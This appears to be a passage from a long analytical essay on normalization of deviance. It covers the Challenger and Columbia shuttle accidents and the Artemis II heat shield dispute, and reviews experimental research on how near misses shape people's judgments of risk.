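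Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night he was trying to prove that it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Vaughan points out that NASA demanded the same quantitative evidence for stopping a launch as for approving one. An unnecessary delay would have wasted some time and money, so a hunch from experienced engineers should have been enough.

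There was also better evidence in the flight record than anyone presented. One plot in the discussion showed the number of damaged field-joint rings against temperature, but only for the seven flights with damage. These ran from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious trend. In the introduction to a 1989 paper, which Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley explain that the plot left out undamaged flights because people felt they carried no information about temperature. Adding them changes the picture:

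| Temperature of the joint | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The table omits one warm flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. A skeptic at Marshall could have replied that all four came after the increase in leak-check pressure, which was known to cause damage. But even among the 15 flights after that increase, six of which had damage, the chance would have been only about 1 in 90. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because the line between cold and warm flights was drawn after seeing the data. Still, "inconclusive" was a poor description of a pattern this strong.

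Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley argued that the most important question was how likely a catastrophic failure was at the forecast temperature of 31°F. A correlation between temperature and O-ring damage would not have settled this, because 31°F was 22 degrees below any previous launch and any answer depended on extrapolation. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* says it is unclear how much of the temperature data anyone had gathered in one place by then. The engineers had a few hours to prepare, and they divided the charts among themselves without reviewing them as a set.

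### Feynman on risk and safety factors

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

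Past launches gave the engineers' figure some support. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

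Engineers also disagreed among themselves. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, and Marshall's engineers estimated it at 1 in 300. The managers to whom Marshall's engineers reported claimed it was 1 in 100,000.

Twenty-four flights without a loss were too few to show whether the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 per flight, so Feynman also looked at problems that hadn't caused a loss. If a system fails once in 100,000 flights, its early flights should all be perfect. The shuttle's early flights had many problems and near failures, which he took as evidence that the risk was much higher than 1 in 100,000.

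Feynman was particularly scathing about the claim that the rings had "a safety factor of three". The erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 had gone through a third of the ring's radius, and in tests a ring failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep. He compared the rings to a bridge designed to hold three times its expected load, so that it can cope with extra weight or flawed material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any crack. The O-ring design did not allow for any erosion either, and without knowing what had stopped the erosion at a third, nobody could be confident that it would stop there again.

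The size of the margin also depended on which numbers one chose. Mulloy told the Commission that rings had sealed with 0.125 inches missing and that the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inches, which gives a factor of nearly two and a half. But earlier reviews had compared a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with a tested limit of 0.095, a margin of between 5% and 6%. The prediction came from a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and Feynman noted that some data points were twice the value of the curve. The prediction also assumed that the primary ring would seal. Boisjoly feared that a cold ring wouldn't seal in time, and the tests on cut rings had taken place at ordinary temperatures. The margin that helped persuade Thiokol's managers therefore had little bearing on the danger he described.

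### Where the accounts disagree

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, that Thiokol's managers changed their advice "to accommodate a major customer", and that the officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that the accident was predictable and that managers had failed to prevent it.

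Vaughan accepts much of this chronology, including the gradual loosening of standards and the failure of information to reach the top, but she disputes the charge of misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the Commission did not understand the language NASA's managers were using. For example, "waiver" sounds to an outsider like brushing a requirement aside, but at NASA it was a formal procedure.

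Vaughan found that managers followed NASA's rules for launch decisions, but the Commission's report seems to contradict this. The Commission found that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that officials at that level apparently did not know about this one. Both findings could be right only if a reporting requirement doesn't count as a rule for launch decisions.

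Boisjoly described managers overriding engineers. He testified that Thiokol's original advice was unanimous as far as he knew, and that no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Vaughan reports that some engineers did favor it but the Commission called only opponents to testify, and that all but two agreed the engineering analysis was flawed. Both accounts can be true, because Boisjoly was describing what people said in the room in Utah, and some of those who disagreed with him may have kept quiet. People at the other sites were also silent. They expected a cancellation while Thiokol's team was off the line, and Marshall's top decision maker was listing whom to call.

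The bigger disagreement is about the preceding years. Vaughan stresses that the engineers who protested that night had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged seals. Boisjoly did not deny this, but told the Commission he had been comfortable flying in familiar conditions because tests showed the backup ring stayed in contact for the first 170 milliseconds. In a July 1985 memo, he called the earlier position a mistake and warned that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. Boisjoly's account better explains how Thiokol reversed its advice against launching, while Vaughan's explains why that advice sounded so weak to Marshall, which had heard the company call the joint acceptable for years.

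Feynman and Vaughan disagree about whether the engineers had good reasons for accepting O-ring damage. Feynman likened the decisions to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance, replies that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis as well as safe returns had convinced people that the joint was sound. She is right about 1984, when NASA had a calculation and a laboratory test to justify accepting erosion, even if both were weaker than they seemed. Feynman's description fits better after June 1985. The calculation had just failed badly for one kind of joint, but NASA kept using it for another kind, mainly because earlier flights had landed safely.

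In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue that engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals and that both learn from experience. Repeated success makes them more confident of further success, so they keep adjusting the system. This "fine-tuning" lowers the odds of success a little each time and continues until there is a serious failure. The explanation requires neither misconduct nor a culture peculiar to NASA. Like Vaughan, Starbuck and Milliken describe a gradual process in which people act in ways that seem sensible to them. Starbuck and Milliken put more weight on success itself and on the different responsibilities of engineers and managers, whereas Vaughan emphasizes a belief that the two groups shared and the political bargains that shaped it.

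Fine-tuning does not always continue until a serious failure, and Feynman's appendix contains a counterexample. He examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, to find out whether the boosters were a special case. NASA had at first certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set their limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials then argued that a crack was only a maintenance problem and that a blade had failed only if it broke. NASA had loosened its standard much as it had for the O-rings, but no blade broke. Engineers changed the blades' shape and surface, and the new ones had not cracked by the time Feynman wrote.

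## How foam strikes became acceptable before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land, and all seven people aboard died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke through the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

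Foam had been hitting shuttles for more than twenty years. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on NASA's decisions, describes how NASA came to treat the strikes as a repair problem.

### A rule against debris

The tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen at hundreds of degrees below zero. Without foam, ice would have built up on the tank, and at launch it could have broken off and damaged the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. Lightly pressing a thumbnail into some of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles left a mark. NASA's design rules therefore allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from material that normal heating wore away. The heat protection only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

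The shuttle's first flight, in 1981, violated the rule when debris damaged so many of Columbia's tiles that technicians replaced more than 300. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. Five years later, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, cited foam strikes to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk.

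The board found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery, and inferred it on the others from dents in the tiles. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand over a fitting that joined the orbiter to the tank. It shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, about 10%.

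Nobody had noticed two of those seven losses until the board asked NASA to review its film. Five of the seven happened on Columbia's flights, and the board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend. It then found that cameras had captured the ramp area on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of Discovery's 30, so the pattern probably reflected differences in camera coverage more than anything about Columbia.

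### What the labels meant

NASA could classify a problem as an "in-flight anomaly". Before the next launch, a particular NASA organization then had to resolve it or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The six bipod losses before Columbia's last flight show how that requirement weakened:

| Date | Foam lost from the left ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an anomaly and closed it after repairing the tiles |
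| January 1990 | The edge of a 28-inch gap in nearby foam | Declared an anomaly, made vent holes in the foam and closed it |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Declared two anomalies and closed both without a cure |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice |
| March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches | Did not notice |
| October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | Declared no anomaly and kept flying while it looked for the cause |

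In 1983 the paperwork for the next flight described the repaired tiles but not any correction to the foam. In 1992 one NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another wrote that foam loss was not a safety issue at all. These labels had different official meanings:

- "In-family" meant that engineers had seen, analyzed and understood the problem before.
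- "Accepted risk" meant a threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and thought unlikely to recur.
- "No safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle.

Managers also called foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected only repairs between flights. Over time they blurred the distinctions between "turnaround," "accepted risk" and "in-family." Foam did not meet the definition of an accepted risk, because it came off on most flights and engineers were still guessing why. "In-family" referred to familiar problems. NASA had introduced the term after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but as a side effect familiar ones got less.

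The closest call before 2003 came in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap, not foam, made 707 dents in Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The commander, Robert Gibson, later told the board that the heat might have burned through the orbiter's skin if the missing tile had not happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. NASA switched to a better nose-cap material and closed the matter.

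After an unusually heavy loss of foam in 1997, NASA spent nine flights testing changes to the foam on another part of the tank. It then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The board noted that this was only the level NASA had been used to before.

### The decision to keep flying

In October 2002, on mission STS-112, a piece of the left bipod ramp hit one of the boosters and left a dent about four inches wide and three deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. Managers led by Ron Dittemore, then the shuttle program manager, instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. The answer was not due until after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped past Columbia's flight.

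On October 31, the tank project argued for flying the next mission, STS-113. It said that no foam loss had caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that the design of the ramp had not changed, and that experienced people had applied the foam. The claim about the design was false. The board found the other arguments exceptionally weak, because foam applied by an unchanged process would keep coming off at the same rate.

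NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would keep their foam. It used a sample of 61 flights, starting just after the last loss it knew about before STS-112. It counted both ramps on each flight, although the right one had never shed foam, so one loss among 122 ramps came to less than 1%. The left ramp had lost foam on about 10% of all flights with good pictures.

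Participants at the meeting classified foam loss as an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue" and approved the launch. STS-113 launched at night and NASA got no pictures, so nobody knows whether it shed foam too.

Managers also had a deadline. NASA had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials denied that the deadline put undue pressure on anyone, but employees said it did, and the board believed them. Yet NASA had grounded the entire fleet that summer over technical problems that technicians found on Discovery, with the same deadline approaching. Managers were willing to lose time over a problem they considered dangerous, so they evidently did not consider foam dangerous. This suggests that normalization played a part in the decision,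 and that managers did not simply see the danger and fly anyway to stay on schedule.

### Sixteen days in orbit

Columbia launched on mission STS-107 on January 16, 2003. The next morning, analysts reviewing the film saw a debris strike larger than any they had seen before. Boeing engineers worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that the foam had hit the orbiter at about 500 miles per hour.

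Engineers used Crater, an equation for how deeply debris will cut into a tile, to predict the damage. Tests of Crater had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for a tile's dense bottom layer. Nobody knew whether it would still overestimate damage so far outside its tested range.

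For the front edge of the wing, the engineers used a similar equation based on tests with ice. It implied that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and the one calculated path that led to the front edge had an angle of 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Both calculations had indicated serious damage, and the engineers overrode them with assumptions that no test supported. These engineers were worried about the strike, yet the long history of harmless foam strikes seems to have influenced them as well as the managers.

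The engineers did know that their analysis was shaky, and they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Three requests went up separate routes:

- The head of the photo group asked a shuttle manager.
- A contractor's manager asked another on behalf of the engineers analyzing the strike.
- Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-led that analysis, emailed his own superiors in the engineering department.

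Two managers contacted the Defense Department to request pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They said no, and she did not ask the engineers who were analyzing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

Rocha's team took this as a refusal. A contractor manager had said that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", and no one on the team knew what that meant. The team needed pictures to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was serious before it could get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the orbiter was unsafe. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he did not want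 to go over his superiors' heads.

On January 24 the team reported that its analysis showed no threat to safety, but stressed that the finding was very uncertain. A manager gave a short oral summary to Ham's team, which soon moved on to discussing how many tiles might need replacing. The official minutes did not mention the strike. Mission Control had already told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

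Managers had doubts about whether foam was harmless. In an email on January 21, Ham called the October argument for flying "lousy". When she asked the next day whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage, the manager Lambert Austin replied "NO" and explained how it could destroy an orbiter. The board acknowledged that the key managers were asking the right question. But they had apparently stopped expecting the answer to matter on any particular flight, so they did little to follow up on their doubts.

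Ham also thought that nothing could be done about serious damage. In a study for the board after the accident, NASA found that astronauts could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. The crew could have survived in orbit until February 15, which might have allowed a rescue by Atlantis or a repair that NASA rated "high risk".

### How the two accidents compare

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia.

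| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | No damage to the O-rings | No debris from the critical part of the tank |
| First known damage | Second mission, 1981 | First mission, 1981 |
| Why it seemed tolerable | A supposed backup ring and safe landings | Foam's low density and safe landings |
| Late warning | Soot past two primary rings, January 1985 | Foam strike on a booster, October 2002 |
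| New condition | Coldest launch | Largest debris strike |
| Time for discussion | One evening before launch | About two weeks after launch |
| Form of discussion | One call among 34 people | Scattered meetings and emails |
| What engineers had to show | That launching was unsafe | That pictures were mandatory |
| Safety staff | Absent from the call | Present but passive |

Time pressure on a single evening could explain the reversal before Challenger, but Columbia's engineers had two weeks and still could not get pictures. This suggests that more time alone would probably not have saved Challenger either.

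Engineers wrote increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the board found no similar memos about foam. O-ring damage surprised people at first, whereas NASA had expected to replace tiles from the start and had budgeted for it, so foam damage looked like more of an existing expense.

The board overstated one similarity between the foam and O-ring problems. It wrote that NASA had downgraded both before the accidents, moving the O-ring joint from the most serious rating to one that assumed a working backup. The Rogers Commission's documents show that NASA made the opposite change in 1982. Only the closing of the O-ring problem reports in January 1986 closely resembles the decision not to declare an anomaly after STS-112.

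### Reforms that did not last

After Challenger, NASA moved control of the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters, to make it harder for centers to keep problems to themselves, and created a headquarters safety office. Vaughan adds that NASA re-examined its whole list of critical parts, set up systems to track anomalies over time, and let working engineers attend every level of the readiness reviews. NASA also promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle.

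Some of these reforms were incomplete from the beginning. The Rogers Commission had wanted the new safety office to have direct authority throughout NASA, but each center kept its own safety staff. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that those staff got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

NASA later undid other reforms. The shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA transferred much of the work to a single contractor, dropped tens of thousands of government inspections and made Johnson Space Center the lead center again. It still had no systematic way to spot trends, and the board was surprised by how long NASA took to produce trend data on request.

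Vaughan argues that the Rogers Commission's diagnosis was too narrow. The commission told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, although Congress and the White House set the budget. It also treated poor communication largely as the fault of particular managers, whom NASA could replace without changing the organization. The Columbia board wanted deeper changes, including an independent technical authority.

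The clean record made the reforms look successful. In 2001 a senior NASA official told the Senate that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. Even all 87 safe missions between the accidents would have been too few to show such a drop.

### What accident histories leave out

Each investigation started from a destroyed shuttle and worked backward. Suppose NASA had tolerated 200 anomalies, and two of them eventually destroyed a shuttle. Anyone who studied only the accidents would find a tolerated anomaly before each one, even though the other 198 had done no serious harm. The board gives no count of tolerated anomalies, so its history cannot show how much a tolerated anomaly raises the risk of an accident.

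Vaughan partly answers this by looking at problems that did stop flights, such as the cracked fuel duct. The board adds wiring faults and cracked parts in the fuel system. These cases show that NASA did not tolerate every problem, and they support Vaughan's view that organizations come to accept the ambiguous ones. But a count of the ambiguous problems that NASA tolerated without an accident is still missing.

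Warnings look clearer to people who know what followed, so the board tried to see each strike as engineers had seen it at the time. Vaughan's account of mixed, weak and routine signals applies to foam as well as O-rings, because a flight with a large foam loss was usually followed by several without one. Like Vaughan, the board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. But it still relied partly on hindsight when it called the strikes of 1988 and 2002 "strong signals", and it admitted that they looked that way in retrospect.

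An estimate made before the accident better shows what NASA could have known. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000, and that debris accounted for roughly 40% of that risk. That is about one loss from debris in 2,500 flights, or about a 4% chance of at least one in 112 flights. A manager who relied on that figure would not have been foolish to keep flying while engineers worked on the foam. However, the figure covered only the tiles, not the wing's front edge, which the foam broke through on Columbia.

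The most convincing criticisms of NASA are those that would hold even if Columbia had landed safely. NASA had never tested what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing. The case for flying STS-113 contained a false statement about the design, and the 99% estimate depended on a badly chosen sample. A reviewer could have found all of these faults in 2002, before the accident.

In 1999, after several close calls, a review team warned NASA that the shuttle program was wrongly using past success to justify accepting more risk. This is good evidence that the pattern was visible before the accident. But the conclusions the board reports from this review are about the program as a whole, so managers could not have used them to decide which of the shuttle's many anomalies to fix first.

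Columbia is also weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it may seem, because she worked for the board as a researcher and writer, and the board systematically compared its evidence with her account of Challenger. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the board did report differences from Challenger. But a team without her account might have put more weight on the budget or on the decisions of a few managers.

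### A test before the outcome

In the dispute over NASA's Orion capsule, people used the term "normalization of deviance" before anyone knew the outcome, which is rare. Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission in 2022. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* describes how inspectors later found that chunks of the capsule's heat shield had broken off during re-entry. NASA decided to carry four astronauts on the next flight, Artemis II, behind a shield of the same material. In February 2026, The Space Review published *Normalization of deviance* with a photograph of the damaged shield at the top.

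Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, tried for months to get NASA's leaders to heed his warnings. AccuWeather reported that he belonged to a group of former NASA employees who opposed putting a crew aboard. Another critic told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, but put the chance of a heat-shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. He objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew.

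NASA's engineering response was to change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to avoid the heating that it blamed for the damage. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Orion's program manager predicted that the shield would still lose some charred material, but much less than before. The television station KEYT reported that mission managers decided unanimously to launch.

The Artemis II capsule splashed down on April 10, 2026 (NASA, *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown*, 2026), and the crew came back safely. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that NASA counted nine spots where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

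The safe return is weak evidence about who was right. A 1 in 5 chance of failure still leaves an 80% chance of success, and a 1 in 50 chance leaves 98%. From safe returns alone, NASA would need about 14 in a row to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5, and about 150 to rule out 1 in 50. TechSpot reported before the launch that critics such as Camarda did not expect a disaster but feared that NASA would take a clean flight as proof of a sound process when luck might have played a part.

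The drop from 103 spots to nine is much better evidence in NASA's favor, because its engineers had predicted less damage on the new path and could have been wrong. It suggests that they understood the problem better than their predecessors had understood foam. It does not show that the shield would be safe on the old path, or how much margin it had on the new one.

The result also does not settle whether "normalization of deviance" was a fair description. NASA investigated the damage at length and changed the flight because of it, which is more than it did about foam after STS-112. But its engineers also went from being surprised by the shield's loss of material to expecting some loss, and an official review approved the change. An outside observer would see much the same five-step cycle that Vaughan described whether the engineering was good or bad. Critics could use the term to identify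 a decision that needed scrutiny, but they still had to examine the heat shield to find out whether the decision was wrong.

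## How people read near misses

The shuttle histories cannot show that safe landings made NASA's managers relax, because the managers also had to consider a schedule, a budget and a contractor. In an experiment, researchers can hold those factors fixed and vary only the outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed.

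If only luck separates a near miss from a failure, the two managers' decisions were equally good and deserve the same rating. But both the students and the NASA staff grouped the near miss with the successes.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, and *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated one of their questions, about a physician who goes ahead with a heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average if the patient lived and 0.88 if he died. The operation's death rate was 8% in the version where he lived and 2% in the other, so people rated the riskier decision higher.

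### Riskier choices after an escape

Dillon and Tinsley also had people make risky decisions themselves. Participants planned a rover's daily operations on a simulated space mission and were given estimates of how much damage its wheels might suffer. In one experiment, according to the paper's online companion, everyone saw the same data on past failures, and one group also got a paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

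Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the calculated probability of failure from how dangerous a situation feels. Someone who often texts while driving may know the accident statistics and still feel safe because every trip so far has ended safely. People who read about near misses also felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other.

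This is plausible but hard to test, because people who have just read a failure rate can repeat it to a researcher without believing it applies to them.

Later studies propose somewhat different mechanisms. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told people about an approaching hurricane. Those who had read about an earlier near miss with no damage felt more optimistic in general and were less likely to protect themselves, although their appetite for risk was unchanged. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021) attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of the case at hand.

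EARTH Magazine's *Our flawed perceptions of risk* describes research finding that people who learn about a rare event from experience give it too little weight in their decisions, even when they estimate its probability correctly. If they have both experience and a stated probability, they tend to rely on the experience. Many overseers have both a failure rate in the manual and years of experience in which nothing has gone wrong.

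Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts, like the general public, became less protective after near misses involving floods and hurricanes.

### Two descriptions of one escape

A near miss can also be frightening. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost did. The study covered several hazards, including hurricanes that threaten cruises and accidents in deep-water oil drilling.

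Suppose a family is deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane. They might hear either of these descriptions:

- **Resilient:** Your house has come through three storms like this one without damage.
- **Vulnerable:** Your house has come through three storms like this one without damage, but in the last one a falling tree crushed a car parked next door.

The forecast and the condition of the house are the same in both descriptions. According to the research, a family who hears the resilient description should be more likely to stay. But the vulnerable description also mentions a fallen tree, which is some evidence about the other trees on the street. Dillon acknowledges in *Close encounters* that evidence of harm "adds information". Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore be a sensible response to that information.

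Resilient near misses substantially reduce precautions, while vulnerable ones leave them about where they would have been anyway, according to the summary of the research in *Interpreting Near Misses* (Sandman, 2014), a column by a risk communication consultant. The 2015 hurricane experiment fits this summary, since people who read about a harmless near miss protected themselves less than either of the other groups. A safety officer who circulates an account of a near miss may therefore do harm if it sounds like an escape, and may gain little even if it sounds alarming.

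Gambling experiments can test the two readings without giving players new facts. In *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017) had people bet on a roulette wheel that sometimes stopped one place short of a loss and sometimes one place past it. Players felt luckier and bet more on the next spin when the wheel had stopped past the loss than when it had stopped short. The odds were the same either way, so learning cannot explain the difference. Near misses as a whole had no effect on betting.

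People can also come to see a near miss as an escape rather than a warning as time passes. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports that people gradually judge a failed attack to have been less close to success, which partly explains why they worry less about another one, and that their worry returns after further attempts.

### When feeling safer is correct

Tinsley and colleagues regard the drop in concern after a near miss as illegitimate, but Sandman argues that it can be rational. Someone who already knows that a mistake blows up a tank one time in 50 should treat each repetition as a warning. But if they have no idea how often the mistake leads to an explosion, each time the tank survives gives them some reason to think the mistake is less dangerous. Sandman suspects that safety professionals usually reason in the first way and their audiences in the second,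 although he had found no study that tested this.

The disagreement becomes clearer if the risk is split into two parts:

risk of harm = (chance that a hazard arises) × (chance that the hazard ends in harm).

A near miss should raise the overseer's estimate of how often the hazard arises, because it has just arisen again, and lower the estimate of how often it ends in harm, because this time it didn't. The estimate of overall risk can rise or fall, depending on which of the two the overseer knew less about. The table represents prior knowledge as a count of past cases, real or imagined, and adds one near miss on the next use.

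| Tally of hazards | Tally of harm | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 uses | 100 in 1,000 hazards | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 100 uses | 1 in 2 hazards | 0.50% | 0.66% |
| 10 in 1,000 uses | 1 in 2 hazards | 0.50% | 0.37% |

In the top row, the overseer has good data on how often the hazard causes harm but little on how often it arises, so a near miss should nearly double the estimated risk. In the bottom row, the overseer knows how often the hazard arises but is guessing how often it causes harm, so a near miss should lower the estimated risk by about a quarter.

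NASA's situation with foam strikes was close to the bottom row, so some decline in concern after each harmless one was reasonable. But the calculation assumes that the next hazard resembles the earlier ones, and the strike on Columbia did not resemble them.

What people can learn from a near miss also depends on why they escaped harm, which a simple tally of escapes doesn't record. Suppose the bookkeeper's software sends a payment to the wrong account. If the bank rejects it because the name and number don't match, she has learned that a safeguard works and will probably work again. She learns very little about next time if she finds out only because a supplier happens to phone about something else and mentions the missing money.

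*The fair reward problem* (2019) suggests grading near misses in critical industries by the probability that each would have become an accident. This is better than counting them, provided that graders estimate that probability from how the system behaves and not from the fact that no accident happened.

### What the experiments rule out

In the rover experiment where everyone saw the same failure data, the extra paragraph is the obvious explanation for the difference in choices. Those choices could still have been reasonable, since the paragraph might have been useful evidence. If the failure data had covered 100 missions with 10 failures, three more safe missions would lower the estimated failure rate only from 10% to 9.7%, which should change very few decisions. A participant who distrusted the data could reasonably lower the estimate much further. Dillon and Tinsley considered such updating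 as an alternative explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily revising their estimate of the probability.

An experiment with known odds removes the problem, because participants have nothing to learn about the odds. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people play 18 rounds with a wheel of 18 fields. Landing on one field cost them 18 units of experimental money, and landing on either field next to it counted as a near miss. Before each spin, participants stated the price at which they would buy or sell insurance against the loss. One randomly chosen round determined their earnings.

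When participants priced insurance individually, near misses made no significant difference. When they traded in a market, buyers offered about 0.26 units more after a near miss, the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley's results would suggest. Heinrich and colleagues think uncertainty about how other traders would react may explain the increase.

The null result is weaker than it sounds, because each participant saw only about two near misses and the group that priced insurance without seeing anyone else's prices had only 16 buyers. Their bids averaged roughly 2.2 units and fell by an estimated 0.15 after a near miss, but the margin of error allows for a fall of about 0.4. The wheel also stopped just short of the loss in this experiment, and Wu and colleagues' players had been more cautious after near misses of that kind.

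Heinrich and colleagues also criticize the earlier studies for relying on hypothetical scenarios. That is fair for most of them, but Dillon and Tinsley's rover task included payoffs for students.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about a harmless near miss makes people more willing to take risks in the scenario they have just read. The evidence that this is an error is weaker, and comes mainly from what people said about probabilities and from a difference in bets at a roulette wheel.

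### Near misses outside the laboratory

People's reactions to real near misses are mixed. Heinrich and colleagues cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse. But Dillon describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after some residents had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm only slightly affected their decisions about whether to leave.

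In *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, students who had a close call on a farm in the past year rated farm work as more dangerous than other students did. They may have learned from the scare, or they may have been doing more dangerous work. A close call with a tractor is also much harder to see as a success than a near miss in a written account of someone else's mission.

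Some organizations treat near misses as data. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a workshop participant explained that insurers use updated storm tracks to recalculate hurricane risk after each near miss. But the industry had ignored an early warning from catastrophe modeler Karen Clark about a major hurricane in Florida, and changed its methods only after Hurricane Andrew. Engineers can also use near misses as data. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that simulation data with a better mix of near misses and failures improved a self-driving vehicle's safety performance by 90%.

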